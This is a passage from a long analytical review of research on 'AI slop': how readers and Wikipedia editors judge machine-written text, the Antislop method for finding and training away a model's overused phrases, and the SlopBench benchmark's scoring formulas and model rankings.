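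Experience helps less when readers have to judge whether a text is slop than when they have to judge whether a machine wrote it. The three copy-editors read news articles from the same collection but barely agreed on which ones were slop. The comparison is imperfect because different people did the two tasks, and the editors weren't chosen for their knowledge of chatbots. Still, they were veterans, so a general lack of skill is unlikely to explain their disagreement. Practice can help readers recognise machine-written text without giving them a shared standard for how good a text has to be.

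### Signs of AI that contradict one another

Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, compared how students and Wikipedia editors explain why they suspect that a text is AI-written. They collected 74 surveys from high-school and undergraduate students in Vermont between June and October 2026, which gave 220 usable free-text answers about what AI writing is like and what gives it away. They also gathered all 11,882 tags that English Wikipedia editors placed on pages between October 2024 and September 2026 to mark suspected AI text. Of these, 6,046 included a reason. The researchers sorted the evidence that people cited but didn't check whether the suspicions were correct.

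Over 90% of the students thought they could tell at least sometimes when AI had written something. But the students gave contradictory signs of AI writing, and the Wikipedia editors contradicted them on some points.

| Aspect | A sign of AI, according to some | A sign of AI, according to others |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "flowery language" (students) | "very plain" (students) |
| Sentences | "long sentences" (students) | "a lot of short sentences" (students) |
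| Mistakes | "errors in grammar" (students) | "lack of grammatical and syntactical errors" (students) |
| Manner | "overly friendly" (students) | "seem overly formal" (students) |
| Opinion | "refusal to commit to an opinion" (students) | "random adjectives that feel opinionated" (editors) |
| Feeling | "no emotion" (students) | "too enthusiastic" (editors) |

Some students contradicted themselves. One wrote in one answer that AI writing hedges and lacks opinions, and in another that it is "very direct". The reasons people give are therefore noisy, and may not be what made them suspicious.

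Within each group, readers agreed fairly well on a few signs. The students rarely contradicted one another about the em dash, which the media had already made notorious, or about a neutral tone without emotion or opinion. The few who associated AI with sentiment described failed attempts at it. The Wikipedia editors' most consistent sign, by contrast, was promotional, opinionated writing that exaggerates the importance of its subject.

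Morgenstern and colleagues explain the reversal by what each group expects. A friend who replies to a personal message in a balanced, detached way seems not to care, but an encyclopaedia entry is supposed to be detached, and an enthusiastic one reads like an advertisement. They conclude that people often suspect AI because of *pragmatic infelicity*, a linguists' term for wording that is correct but wrong for the situation. The students' phrasing supports this, since they often objected to text that was "too" detailed or "overly" polite. One complained of "grammar stuff you do not need for texting someone". *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) reports similar comments from an experiment with machine-written online discussions, in which participants mentioned excessive politeness and replies that didn't suit the context.

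The two groups never judged the same texts, though, so their disagreement could have another explanation. The students answered general questions, mostly from memory, while the editors were justifying tags on particular pages. A chatbot's writing might well be effusive in a biography and hedged in an answer to a moral question, so both groups could be accurately describing different machine text. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to show both groups the same passages, presented once as a message and once as an encyclopaedia entry. Three of the 797 editors also placed about 70% of the tags that the researchers could trace to an editor, so the Wikipedia evidence depends heavily on a few people.

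### Agreement that people learn from a list

Wikipedia's editors maintain an essay, *Signs of AI writing*, that lists features they have noticed in suspect pages, and they use it to explain why they tag later ones. Morgenstern and colleagues measured how quickly new words appear as editors' reasons for tagging pages accumulate, using an exponent that would be near 1 if almost every word were new and near 0 if editors had stopped adding new words. The exponent was 0.44 for reasons that cite the essay and 0.60 for the rest, so editors who cite it draw on a narrower vocabulary.

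The reasons have also become shorter. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of reasons that named a feature of the text fell from about 80% to under 20%, while the share that cited an outside authority rose above 80%. From July, that authority was usually a noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up of AI text. When the reason is only a link to the noticeboard, readers can't learn from it what is wrong with the page. The three busiest editors adopted the practice first, and others followed about two months later.

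Agreement in such a community might rise only because its members have learned the same list, and not because they have become better at recognising AI text. Their labels would then be more reliable without being more valid. The same applies to any annotation guide that names stock phrases, because raters who search for those phrases will agree about them whether or not the phrases bother ordinary readers.

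People also use lists made for one kind of writing on other kinds. *Humanizer*, an add-on for AI agents with over 63,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, turns Wikipedia's signs into a numbered list of patterns to remove from text. Encyclopaedia editors have good reason to remove enthusiasm, but someone using the tool on a wedding speech may not.

### Accusations against human writers

People who complain about AI writing online are often complaining about text that a human wrote. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) analysed 25 million Hacker News and Reddit comments from 2023 to 2026. Among accusations of AI use, the share that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and 94% of those insults included the word "slop". Older terms for inauthentic posting, such as "shill", did not become similarly more common, so commenters had not simply grown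 more suspicious of everything.

Miklian and Katsos then compared comments that people had accused of being AI-written with similar comments that had drawn no accusation. The features that statistically separate AI text from human text did not predict which human comments people accused. AI may have written some of the supposedly human comments, but if accusers could recognise those, the features should have predicted accusations better.

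The result arises because the two comparisons are different. A feature separates AI text from human text if machines use it more often than people do. It predicts accusations against people only if readers notice it and hold it against the writer. Suppose machines use semicolons three times as often as people. A detector can use that difference, but a reader who has never counted semicolons won't, and may instead accuse whoever sounds smug or disagrees with the rest of the thread. Miklian and Katsos conclude that accusations do very little to screen for AI and increasingly serve to mark who belongs in a community.

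Morgenstern and colleagues showed Vermont students an exchange in which one person condemns ghosting (ending contact without explanation), another replies that some situations are more complicated, and the first person responds, "this feels very chatgpt". Asked why the first person said this, many students pointed to the reply's dashes or balanced tone. Others thought the first person wanted to end the argument. One wrote that such a remark "shuts down the ability to bring genuine concerns up".

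When book reviewers say that AI wrote a book, they can be complaining about its quality. Dibia collected 863 reviews with one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers and had a language model score how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. Only 4.4% of the reviews passed the threshold for suspicion. The rate was 5.7% for gardening books and 35.1% for books about generative AI, though the latter is just 13 of 37 reviews. Suspicious reviewers complained more than other critics about shallow content (by 0.90 standard deviations) and poor presentation (by 0.78).

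Dibia distinguishes reviewers who use "AI-generated" as shorthand for formulaic writing from cases where several reviewers of one book independently cite concrete evidence, such as an author who doesn't exist. Independent reports of the same evidence are hard to attribute to chance or mood, so they deserve more weight than an equal number of vague complaints. The high rate of suspicion for books on generative AI is harder to interpret. Those books may contain more machine-generated text, their readers may know chatbots better, or the subject may make readers think of AI.

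Satisfied buyers can also outnumber suspicious ones. The book that drew the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews cited AI authorship.

### Separate rankings for 115 voters

Readers with stable tastes should disagree predictably. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) looked for such differences in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two models and choose the better one. The votes concern overall preference, not slop. The researchers ranked the models for each of the 115 users with at least 25 votes, then correlated each ranking with the one for all users together. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.

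They ranked the models by two methods. Elo, which comes from chess, raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's after every vote. Bradley–Terry fits all the votes at once and gives each model a strength β, so that model *a* beats model *b* with probability β_a / (β_a + β_b). With Bradley–Terry, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04, and 57% of users were below 0.1. With Elo, the average was 0.43.

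Gârbacea and colleagues take the lower figure as the better guide to how much people differ, because they think Elo smooths each user's ranking towards the overall one. That is doubtful, because each user's Elo ratings start equal and change only with that user's votes. Smoothing would therefore pull the models towards a tie, not towards the overall ranking. The correlation of 0.43 must come from the votes themselves, so most users agree with the overall ranking to some extent.

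The 0.04 is probably due in large part to sparse data. Each user asked 59 different questions on average. If each question led to one vote, and the votes were spread over 20 models, each model was in about six comparisons per user. Roongta and colleagues calculate that 162 comparisons per model give a standard error of about 27 Elo points, which implies about 140 points for six comparisons. A model that is 140 points better than another wins 69% of the time, so two users with identical tastes could easily end up with very different rankings.

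There is some evidence that readers differ in ways that aren't just noise. Gârbacea and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a user's ratings of models from the topics and style of that user's questions. On 18 users held out of training, its average error for Elo was 35% lower than that of predicting the average ratings for everybody. Pure noise couldn't be predicted this way. The improvement is probably overstated, though, because the researchers also used those 18 users to choose the network's design. The users also asked their own questions, so a programmer and a novelist could rank the models differently because they saw different answers, even if they would agree about the same answer.

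### Averaging labels or keeping readers apart

Averaging readers' answers works well when the question has a correct answer, as the majority vote on authorship shows. When readers want different things, an average can completely hide their disagreement. Suppose 100 members of a gardening club, half experienced and half beginners, rate three notices from 1 (fine) to 5 (slop).

| Notice | 50 experienced members | 50 beginners | Average |
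|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, with every step explained | All give 5 | All give 1 | 3 |
| Annual meeting | All give 3 | All give 3 | 3 |
| Plant sale | 25 give 1, 25 give 5 | 25 give 1, 25 give 5 | 3 |

An editor who sees only the averages will treat the three notices alike. The full distribution of ratings shows that the annual meeting notice mildly disappointed everyone, but the other two still look identical, each with 50 ratings of 1 and 50 of 5. The editor needs to know who gave which rating to see that the pruning notice suits beginners and annoys experienced members, so the club should write two versions of it.

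Whether readers are experienced members or beginners doesn't explain their disagreement about the plant sale text. The editor could ask the same people to rate the text again a week later. If they repeat their ratings, they differ in some other stable way, and if the ratings change at random, the disagreement was noise.

A yes-or-no label holds less information than a rating. When readers only label a text as slop or not, their disagreement is recorded as a single number, the share who said yes. That share can be the same for a text that every reader finds borderline and one that half of them hate. If the labels are then reduced to a majority vote, the share is lost too.

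The loss matters when developers train a reward model on averaged labels. Suppose the club has 60 beginners and 40 experienced members, and a short pruning notice gets the opposite ratings from the long one. The long notice averages 2.6 and the short one 3.4. A model trained to get the better (lower) average will always write the long notice, and 40 members will always get text they give the worst possible rating.

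Modelling every reader separately avoids this but needs far more data. Ranking 20 models for one person with a standard error of 27 Elo points would take about 1,620 votes from that person. Pooling similar readers needs less data. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest inferring a user's type from a few questions and publishing a separate ranking for each type. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) keeps a single ranking but examines whether it is stable with respect to models that a large enough subgroup of users collectively prefers. Any method that relies on fixed groups still requires somebody to choose them, and a poor choice can hide a real division, as it might for the plant sale.

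## Counting overused words and phrases with Antislop

Researchers can identify the words and phrases a model uses far more often than people do without relying on readers, who disagree about which texts are slop. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to list a model's overused phrases, block them as the model writes, and train it to stop producing them. The paper came out in October 2025 and was published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Paech and colleagues use "slop" to mean repetitive wording, while acknowledging that people also apply the term to themes and writing styles. They chose words and phrases because these are fairly easy to extract, so the method measures surface slop.

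### Finding a model's favourite phrases

The researcher generates many texts with a model and counts every word and every sequence of two or three words. Dividing each pattern's rate by its rate in a human baseline, a body of human writing, gives the over-representation ratio:

ρ(p) = f_LLM(p) / f_human(p)

Here f_LLM(p) and f_human(p) are the frequencies of pattern *p* in the model's texts and in the baseline. The patterns with the highest ratios go on the list.

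Suppose a model writes stories totalling 1 million words, and the baseline is 10 million words of human stories.

| Pattern | Count, model | Count, baseline | Model rate per million words | Human rate per million words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "said softly" | 400 | 2,000 | 400 | 200 | 2 |
| "shimmering" | 300 | 200 | 300 | 20 | 15 |
| "quiet dread" | 45 | 3 | 45 | 0.3 | 150 |
| "lantern hummed softly" | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | undefined |

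The model's most frequent phrase, "said softly", has the lowest ratio because people use it often too. "Quiet dread" has a ratio of 150, but that figure is based on only three human uses. With six, the ratio would be 75.

The humming lantern has no ratio because its baseline count is zero. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every baseline count, but the choice of constant affects the ranking. Adding 0.5 gives the lantern a ratio of 180 and "quiet dread" about 129. Adding 1 gives them 90 and about 113, which reverses their order. People may also use a phrase that has a baseline count of zero. If they use it once in 20 million words, a baseline of 10 million words has about a 60% chance of missing it.

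Paech and colleagues list patterns that never occur in their baseline separately and set quotas for them. Their settings for a list of 2,000 patterns take 920 words that occur in the baseline and 80 that don't. They also take 300 two-word sequences that occur in it and 200 that don't, and the same numbers of three-word sequences. Nearly a quarter of the patterns therefore never occur in the baseline. Leaving these out would lose some patterns that are characteristic of generated text. The ranking in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) identified "revolutionize" and "revitalize" among words that were rare or missing in the human text.

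One strange output can also distort a ratio. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared models' vocabulary with people's in *Do LLMs write like humans?*. A small Llama model seemed to use "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one document. Paech and colleagues guard against this by requiring a pattern to appear in responses to at least three different prompts.

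### Profiles of 67 models

For their main analysis, Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts posted on Reddit. They took the rates at which people use single words from wordfreq, a library of general word frequencies. For word sequences, they took the human rates from Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. They dropped very common words before counting sequences, so "voice barely above a whisper" became "voice barely whisper".

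Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people did and the phrase "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often. Mistral Small 3.1 produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts.

A model's "slop fingerprint" consists of the 120 words, 40 two-word sequences and 40 three-word sequences most over-represented in its output. Across 67 models, "flickered" was on 98.5% of the word lists, and "voice barely whisper" was on 68.7% of the three-word lists. Paech and colleagues then measured how differently each pair of models ranked these patterns and grouped the models with the most similar rankings. Models tended to group by family. The researchers therefore recommend a separate list for each model, whereas *SlopBench* looks for the same seventeen constructions in every model.

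The single-word lists are less convincing than the lists of sequences, because the baseline for sequences contains a lot of fiction. "Muttered" appears on 82% of the single-word lists and "nodded" on 73%, but a human novelist would seem to overuse both words too, since wordfreq covers general writing such as news and encyclopaedia articles. "Containment" and "addendum" are each on about three quarters of the lists, probably because some prompts lead to stories in the form of official reports.

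### Blocking phrases as the model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. The crudest way to block a word is to ban its first token. But if "catatonic" begins with the token "cat", banning "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token. When Paech and colleagues banned the first tokens of 8,000 patterns, Gemma's writing score fell from about 68 to 28 out of 100.

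Their *sampler*, the program that picks each token, waits until a whole listed phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again. The new probability is:

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

The setting *s* runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (effectively a complete ban). The sampler also discards any candidate whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely candidate's, so that it doesn't replace a cliché with nonsense.

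In one Antislop example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. With *s* at 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. The probability of "Mural" is only about 5% of that, below the example's cutoff of 10%, so the sampler keeps "Tapestry". In tests with *s* at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the listed patterns from ordinary stories but still allowed them when the prompt asked for them.

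At full strength, the sampler removed every listed pattern, but it cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so the same text took roughly 3 to 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases, since most users wouldn't need such a long list.

### Training the habit out of the model

To avoid this delay, Paech and colleagues use the sampler's corrections to train the model. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the text so far, the rejected token and some plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The training method, *final token preference optimization* (FTPO), makes the alternatives more likely than the rejected token at that point.

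FTPO works on *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let Δ be an alternative's logit minus the rejected token's logit, and let *m* be the margin by which the alternative should win. The penalty for that alternative is:

ln(1 + e^(m − Δ)), weighted by (m − Δ)/m, with the weight kept between 0 and 1

Once the alternative leads by *m*, its weight is zero and that comparison no longer contributes to training. The default margin is 2, which makes the alternative about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token. Two penalties limit side effects. One applies when the logit of the rejected token or an alternative moves more than an allowed amount from its original value. The other applies to any change in the logits of all other tokens.

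When the researchers effectively removed the margin, the model began repeating single words and its writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6. When they tightened the restraint on the rejected token and its alternatives, the writing score was 69.7, but training removed only 56% of the listed patterns.

The main comparison was with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), an established method that also trains on preferred and rejected outputs. The results for Gemma were:

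| Training | Patterns on the list | Reduction in listed patterns | Writing quality | Long stories | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
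| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

FTPO's results on other tests are more mixed than the abstract's claim that it maintains or improves performance. With a list of 2,000 patterns, the general-knowledge score fell by 3.1 percentage points and the long-story score by 3.8 points, but neither fell with 8,000. It would be odd for a shorter list to do more harm, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs. FTPO removed 89% of the listed patterns from Mistral Small 3.2 but only 66% from Llama 3.3 70B, which was prone to repetition and needed gentler training.

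The comparison understates how well DPO can perform. With a stronger constraint on how far training could change the model, DPO removed 75% of a 1,000-pattern list and lost less than 1% in quality, but FTPO removed 94% of the same list.

All these reductions count only the patterns on the original list. A model that stops naming princesses "Elara" might start naming most of them "Isolde", and the reduction would be just as large. The software can look for newly overused patterns in a second round, but the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list don't add any. There is some evidence that the model did more than swap one cliché for another. The researchers made a new profile of an FTPO-trained Gemma, and it was closer to those of human authors than any other tested model's.

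### Who judged the writing

Language models gave all the writing scores. GPT-5 rated the ordinary stories on spelling and grammar, formatting errors, coherence, consistency of tense and perspective, repetition, and overall quality. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long stories. Paech and colleagues encourage others to repeat the quality tests with human raters.

Five of GPT-5's six criteria mainly detect damage, so the scores are reasonable evidence that FTPO didn't break the model but weak evidence that the stories became better to read. *Anti-slopping*, a summary from Thoughtworks, the technology consultancy where co-author Allen Roush works, describes slop as "recognizable and bland", but none of the six criteria measures blandness.

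Removing about 90% of the listed patterns hardly changed the quality score GPT-5 gave the writing. Either the phrases matter little to quality or GPT-5 doesn't penalize them. The second explanation is plausible, since GPT-5 also failed to identify most of the texts that copy-editors had called slop in the study by Shaib and colleagues.

*Antislop* doesn't establish that people prefer text without the overused phrases. An exploratory experiment with readers in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) was inconclusive overall, although participants became wary of "delve" in the first sentence of an abstract. They may have been wary only because they suspected that a machine had written it.

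### Excess words and unusual grammar

Researchers have used stylometric measures similar to the over-representation ratio to trace language models in scientific writing. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) examined 15.1 million abstracts. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to estimate the share of 2024 abstracts that would have contained it without ChatGPT. They then compared the actual share *p* with this expected share *q*, using both the ratio p/q and the gap p − q.

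The ratio highlights rare words such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The gap highlights common words such as "potential", which appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts. Antislop ranks patterns only by ratio, so it can miss a common word that a model uses slightly too often in almost every text.

By combining this gap across many words, Kobak and colleagues estimated that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. The estimate applies to the whole collection and can't identify which abstracts were processed. It also can't distinguish text that a model edited from text by people who had picked up the model's vocabulary.

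Reinhart and colleagues measured 66 features of wording and grammar in human and model text. They gave models about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the person had written next. The texts ranged from podcast transcripts to academic articles. GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences contains two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." A phrase list would probably miss this pattern, because the words change each time.

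The base versions of Llama 3, which only continue a text, used most of the features at close to human rates. The versions trained to follow instructions differed much more from people. This suggests that much of the machine style comes from instruction training rather than from the text the models first learned from.

### Lists for one kind of writing

A phrase that is overused in one genre may be normal in another. Reinhart and colleagues found "tapestry" in 23% of GPT-4o's outputs across a mix of genres. They point out that many of the words the models overuse are unremarkable in fiction but conspicuous in a news report. Paech and colleagues warn that their lists come from creative writing and that professional writing would need different ones.

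Word counts also depend on a text's subject. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) searched 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction for 17 words associated with AI. "Tapestry" peaked in 1995, when researchers were writing about a software system of that name.

A word list made for a particular field can also detect more model-assisted writing. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) first used a list drawn from studies of biomedicine and computer science, then built their own from words that had become more common in every branch of astronomy, including "noteworthy" and "conversely". Using the same fitting method, they estimated that 67% of 2025 papers had help from a model with the borrowed list, and 80% with the astronomy list. The margins of error overlap,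 but a borrowed list may well miss some signs of model use in astronomy.

### How phrase lists age

In the conference papers that Kosch and colleagues studied, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 tokens in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. In the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. Of the 17 words, 11 had more than doubled by 2024, but only 6 were still at double their earlier rate in 2026.

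Authors kept using models during the decline. Saad and Ting estimate that papers written with a model's help used the listed words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 and 1.5 times in 2026. Over the same period, the estimated share of such papers grew, reaching 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. Someone who only counted the listed words would underestimate that growth. In biomedicine, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) puts the share at 89% by the end of 2025.

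The biomedical figure may be too high, because it depends on how many papers contain at least one listed word, and longer papers are more likely to contain any given word. Saad and Ting applied this method to astronomy papers, which have been getting longer, and estimated from neutral words such as "galaxy" and "temperature" that 51% of papers had help from a model. Holzwarth and colleagues avoid most of this problem in their results for passages of 255 words, where the highest figure was 68%, for discussion sections.

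Word lists go out of date because both writers and models change. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found that use of "delve" began to fall soon after people publicly identified it as a ChatGPT word in early 2024, while use of "significant" kept rising. They suggest that some authors had started to select or edit the model's output. Newer models have also dropped "delve" and "intricate", according to *Beyond Via* (2026). In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), the words that five models favoured varied more with the model's year than with its maker. A list frozen in 2024 would therefore undercount use in 2026.

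Some overused words last longer than others. Reinhart's reading notes, *llm style*, describe a 2026 study by Hamilton and Mimno in which four models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote 20,000 stories. Nearly 90% of the stories contained names such as Elias, Mara or Elara, settings such as lighthouses, or occupations such as clockmaker.

Antislop can account for changes in models by making a new list for each one, but it doesn't account for changes in how people write. If people adopt the phrases a model overuses, a baseline of recent human writing will contain them too, and the ratio of model to human frequency will fall even though the model writes as before. An old baseline avoids this but makes newer human expressions look machine-made.

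### Avoiding every phrase and saying nothing

Antislop compares phrases with a baseline, so it can't detect a lack of content. For example, it would leave alone this answer to a question about storing bread, which is plainly worded but gives no useful advice: "You can keep bread in several places. Each works for some people. Think about your kitchen and how much bread you eat, then pick one."

Grades offer some indirect evidence that the use of stock words can change without a change in quality. According to Reinhart's notes, Mak and Walasek (2025) studied 4,820 reports by psychology undergraduates in Britain. The students' use of eight words associated with ChatGPT rose sharply in 2023 and 2024 and fell in 2025, but their grades stayed stable. The study didn't remove the words from reports and have the reports regraded, so other changes could have hidden an effect of the words on grades.

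## SlopBench and the ranking of models by countable habits

Antislop makes a separate list of overused phrases for each model, which is useful for training a model out of its habits but not for choosing between models. Roongta and colleagues built SlopBench, released in September 2026, to help with that choice. It measures the same four habits in 18 models and combines them into one score, where lower means less surface slop. The researchers checked their ranking in three ways, and none of the checks confirmed it.

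The benchmark has 112 invented writing tasks: 30 emails, 27 essays, 27 workplace chat messages and 28 social media posts. Each task specifies a writer, a recipient, a goal and a target length. In one task, for example, the model has to decline a discount, and in another it has to thank a supplier. Each model did each task up to ten times, which gave 19,928 outputs. The repetition matters because a single email can't show whether a model keeps opening its emails the same way.

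All three researchers are affiliated with Slashy, a San Francisco startup that makes an AI email client and chooses among other companies' models for it. They set the weights of the four measures without deriving them from readers' judgments. They didn't register their plan in advance, and the public code appeared in a single batch, so outsiders can't verify that they fixed the weights before they saw the results. But anyone can recompute the scores with different weights, because the tasks, outputs and scoring code are public.

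### The four measures and how they combine

*Excess length* compares the number of words *n* in an output with the task's upper limit *u*:

excess = max(0, n/u − 1)

An output within the limit has an excess of 0, and one twice the limit has an excess of 1. The length score C is 100 times the average excess, capped at 100.

*Repeated openings* are about the first five words of a model's *N* answers to the same task. Let *p* be the share of answers that begin with the most common five words. Even if all ten answers begin differently, *p* is 0.1, so the formula subtracts that floor:

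T = 100 × (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

If a model starts 6 of 10 answers with the same words, *p* is 0.6 and T is 100 × (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 56. SlopBench averages *p* over all the tasks before it applies the formula. Only exact matches count, so "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" are different openings.

*Paragraph rhythm* is about whether a model's paragraphs are all roughly the same length. The program takes the standard deviation of paragraph lengths within each output and averages it over the model's outputs (v_m). It compares this with the same average for human writing (v_h):

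R = 100 × (1 − v_m / v_h), but never below 0

If the standard deviation averages 20 words in people's emails and 15 in a model's, R is 25.

*Fixed constructions* are sixteen kinds of wording or punctuation, including "circle back", "not X but Y", groups of three and the em dash. (The program counts a seventeenth, dashes in general, but leaves it out of the score so that em dashes don't count twice.) If a model uses a construction at rate *r* and people use it at rate *h*, its score is:

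50 × (r/h − 1), kept between 0 and 100

A construction scores 0 if the model uses it no more often than people do, 100 if the model uses it at least three times as often, and on a sliding scale in between. If people never use the construction but the model does, it scores 50. The overall construction score L is the average of these scores. The sliding scale hardly mattered in practice. Of the 64 combinations of 16 constructions and four kinds of writing, 33 had a median score across models of 0, 15 had a median of 100, and only one had a median on the sliding scale.

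The composite is a weighted sum:

score = 0.35C + 0.30T + 0.20R + 0.15L

Suppose a model's emails score 10 for length, 56 for openings, 20 for rhythm and 40 for constructions. The composite is 3.5 + 16.8 + 4.0 + 6.0 = 30.3.

The rhythm measure, R, works only for email. The human essays and social posts have no usable paragraph breaks, so SlopBench drops R for those two kinds and divides by the remaining weight, 0.80. If the invented model had the same other habits in its essays, it would score 26.3 / 0.80 = 32.9. Paragraphs in people's chat messages vary so little in length that every model gets 0 for rhythm there. R still keeps its weight for chat, so the same habits would score 26.3. A lower score for chat than for essays may therefore reflect only this difference in calculation. The overall score is the simple average of the scores for the four kinds of text.

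### A ranking with one firm place

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the lowest overall score, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, had the highest. The table shows seven of the 18 models, where rank 1 means the most slop and rank 18 the least.

| Model | Overall | Range of ranks | Email | Essays | Chat | Social posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 40.6 | 1 | 39.9 | 42.6 | 32.1 | 47.8 |
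| Claude Fable 5 | 35.6 | 2–3 | 43.4 | 32.1 | 27.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.8 | 9–12 | 39.3 | 18.9 | 21.8 | 30.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.9 | 12–16 | 33.6 | 27.4 | 18.1 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.8 | 8–18 | 20.3 | 20.9 | 13.5 | 40.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 23.1 | 12–18 | 35.7 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 23.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1 | 16–18 | 26.9 | 16.7 | 16.1 | 24.6 |

Roongta and colleagues calculated the ranges by resampling. They drew a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, so some tasks appeared more than once and others not at all, and ranked the models again. They did this 500 times, and each range covers the middle 95% of a model's ranks. Only Mistral Large's range was a single rank. Four models, including Kimi, could plausibly be the cleanest.

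The researchers also tried 500 random sets of weights. Mistral Large had the highest score in 97% of them, Kimi had the lowest in 58%, and no set preserved the whole order of 18 models. The last result is less serious than it sounds, because two models are tied at 23.1 and two at 31.7, so a tiny change in the weights can swap them. The figure for Kimi matters more, because many people consult a ranking like this only to find the best model, and in 42% of the trials another model ranked best.

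The best model also depends on the kind of writing. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest, and so best, scores for email and chat, Muse Spark 1.1 for essays and Claude Haiku 4.5 for social posts. Kimi did not come first for any kind. Even Mistral Large was not the worst at everything, since Claude Fable 5 had a higher score for email.

Repeated openings account for nearly all of the 19.5-point gap between Mistral Large and Kimi. Mistral Large scored 91.2 on openings and Kimi scored 32.2, while their differences on the other three measures nearly cancel. Across all the models, opening scores ranged over 66 points and scores on each of the other measures ranged over about 17, so openings affect the ranking more than their weight of 0.30 suggests.

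A repeated opening in an email may just be a polite greeting. For 474 of 536 combinations of a model and an email task, the most common opening was a greeting to the person named in the task, such as "hi carol thanks for reaching". Some tasks also leave little choice of opening. In one follow-up email, 78% of the outputs from all 18 models began with the same five words. But greetings don't explain why Mistral Large stands out. When the researchers removed greetings and headings, its score fell only to 90.0, and no model moved more than two places in the ranking.

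Some of the differences may come from how the researchers accessed the models. They used outside resellers for six of them, including Kimi and Mistral Large. A reseller may run a compressed version of a model or use different default settings, and the researchers didn't check for this.

### Three replies that doubled a score

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest length score of any model, 19.2, although its typical output was 28% shorter than the task's limit. On one task that asked for 25 to 70 words, it produced three replies of 2,150 to 2,454 words. A reply of 2,300 words has an excess of about 32, so it counts as much as 32 replies that are each twice the limit.

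SlopBench caps the average excess but not the excess of each output. If it capped each output's excess at 1 before averaging, DeepSeek's length score would be 8.3. Most of the difference comes from those three replies, out of 1,120. They also help explain why DeepSeek's rank ranges from 8 to 18. A random resample leaves out any given task about 36% of the time, and DeepSeek does much better when the task that produced those replies is missing.

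Whether to cap each output depends on what the score is for. Someone who sends text automatically may care a great deal about a model that occasionally writes 2,300 words instead of 70. But readers who complain of padding usually mean a habit rather than a rare malfunction. No model in the benchmark habitually exceeded the limit, since every model's median output was within it.

### A detector that gives every text the same score

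Roongta and colleagues next tested whether an AI detector could rank degrees of slop. They gave the commercial detector Pangram 18 texts by six of the models, and it rated all 18 as 100% AI-generated.

All eighteen texts were machine-written, so the detector was right every time. But it gave them all the same value, so it can't rank them, and its results neither support nor contradict SlopBench. Eighteen texts are too few to show that Pangram gives all machine writing the same value. If its values did vary, someone would still have to show that they varied with slop and not with something else, such as length.

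### Lexical diversity points the wrong way

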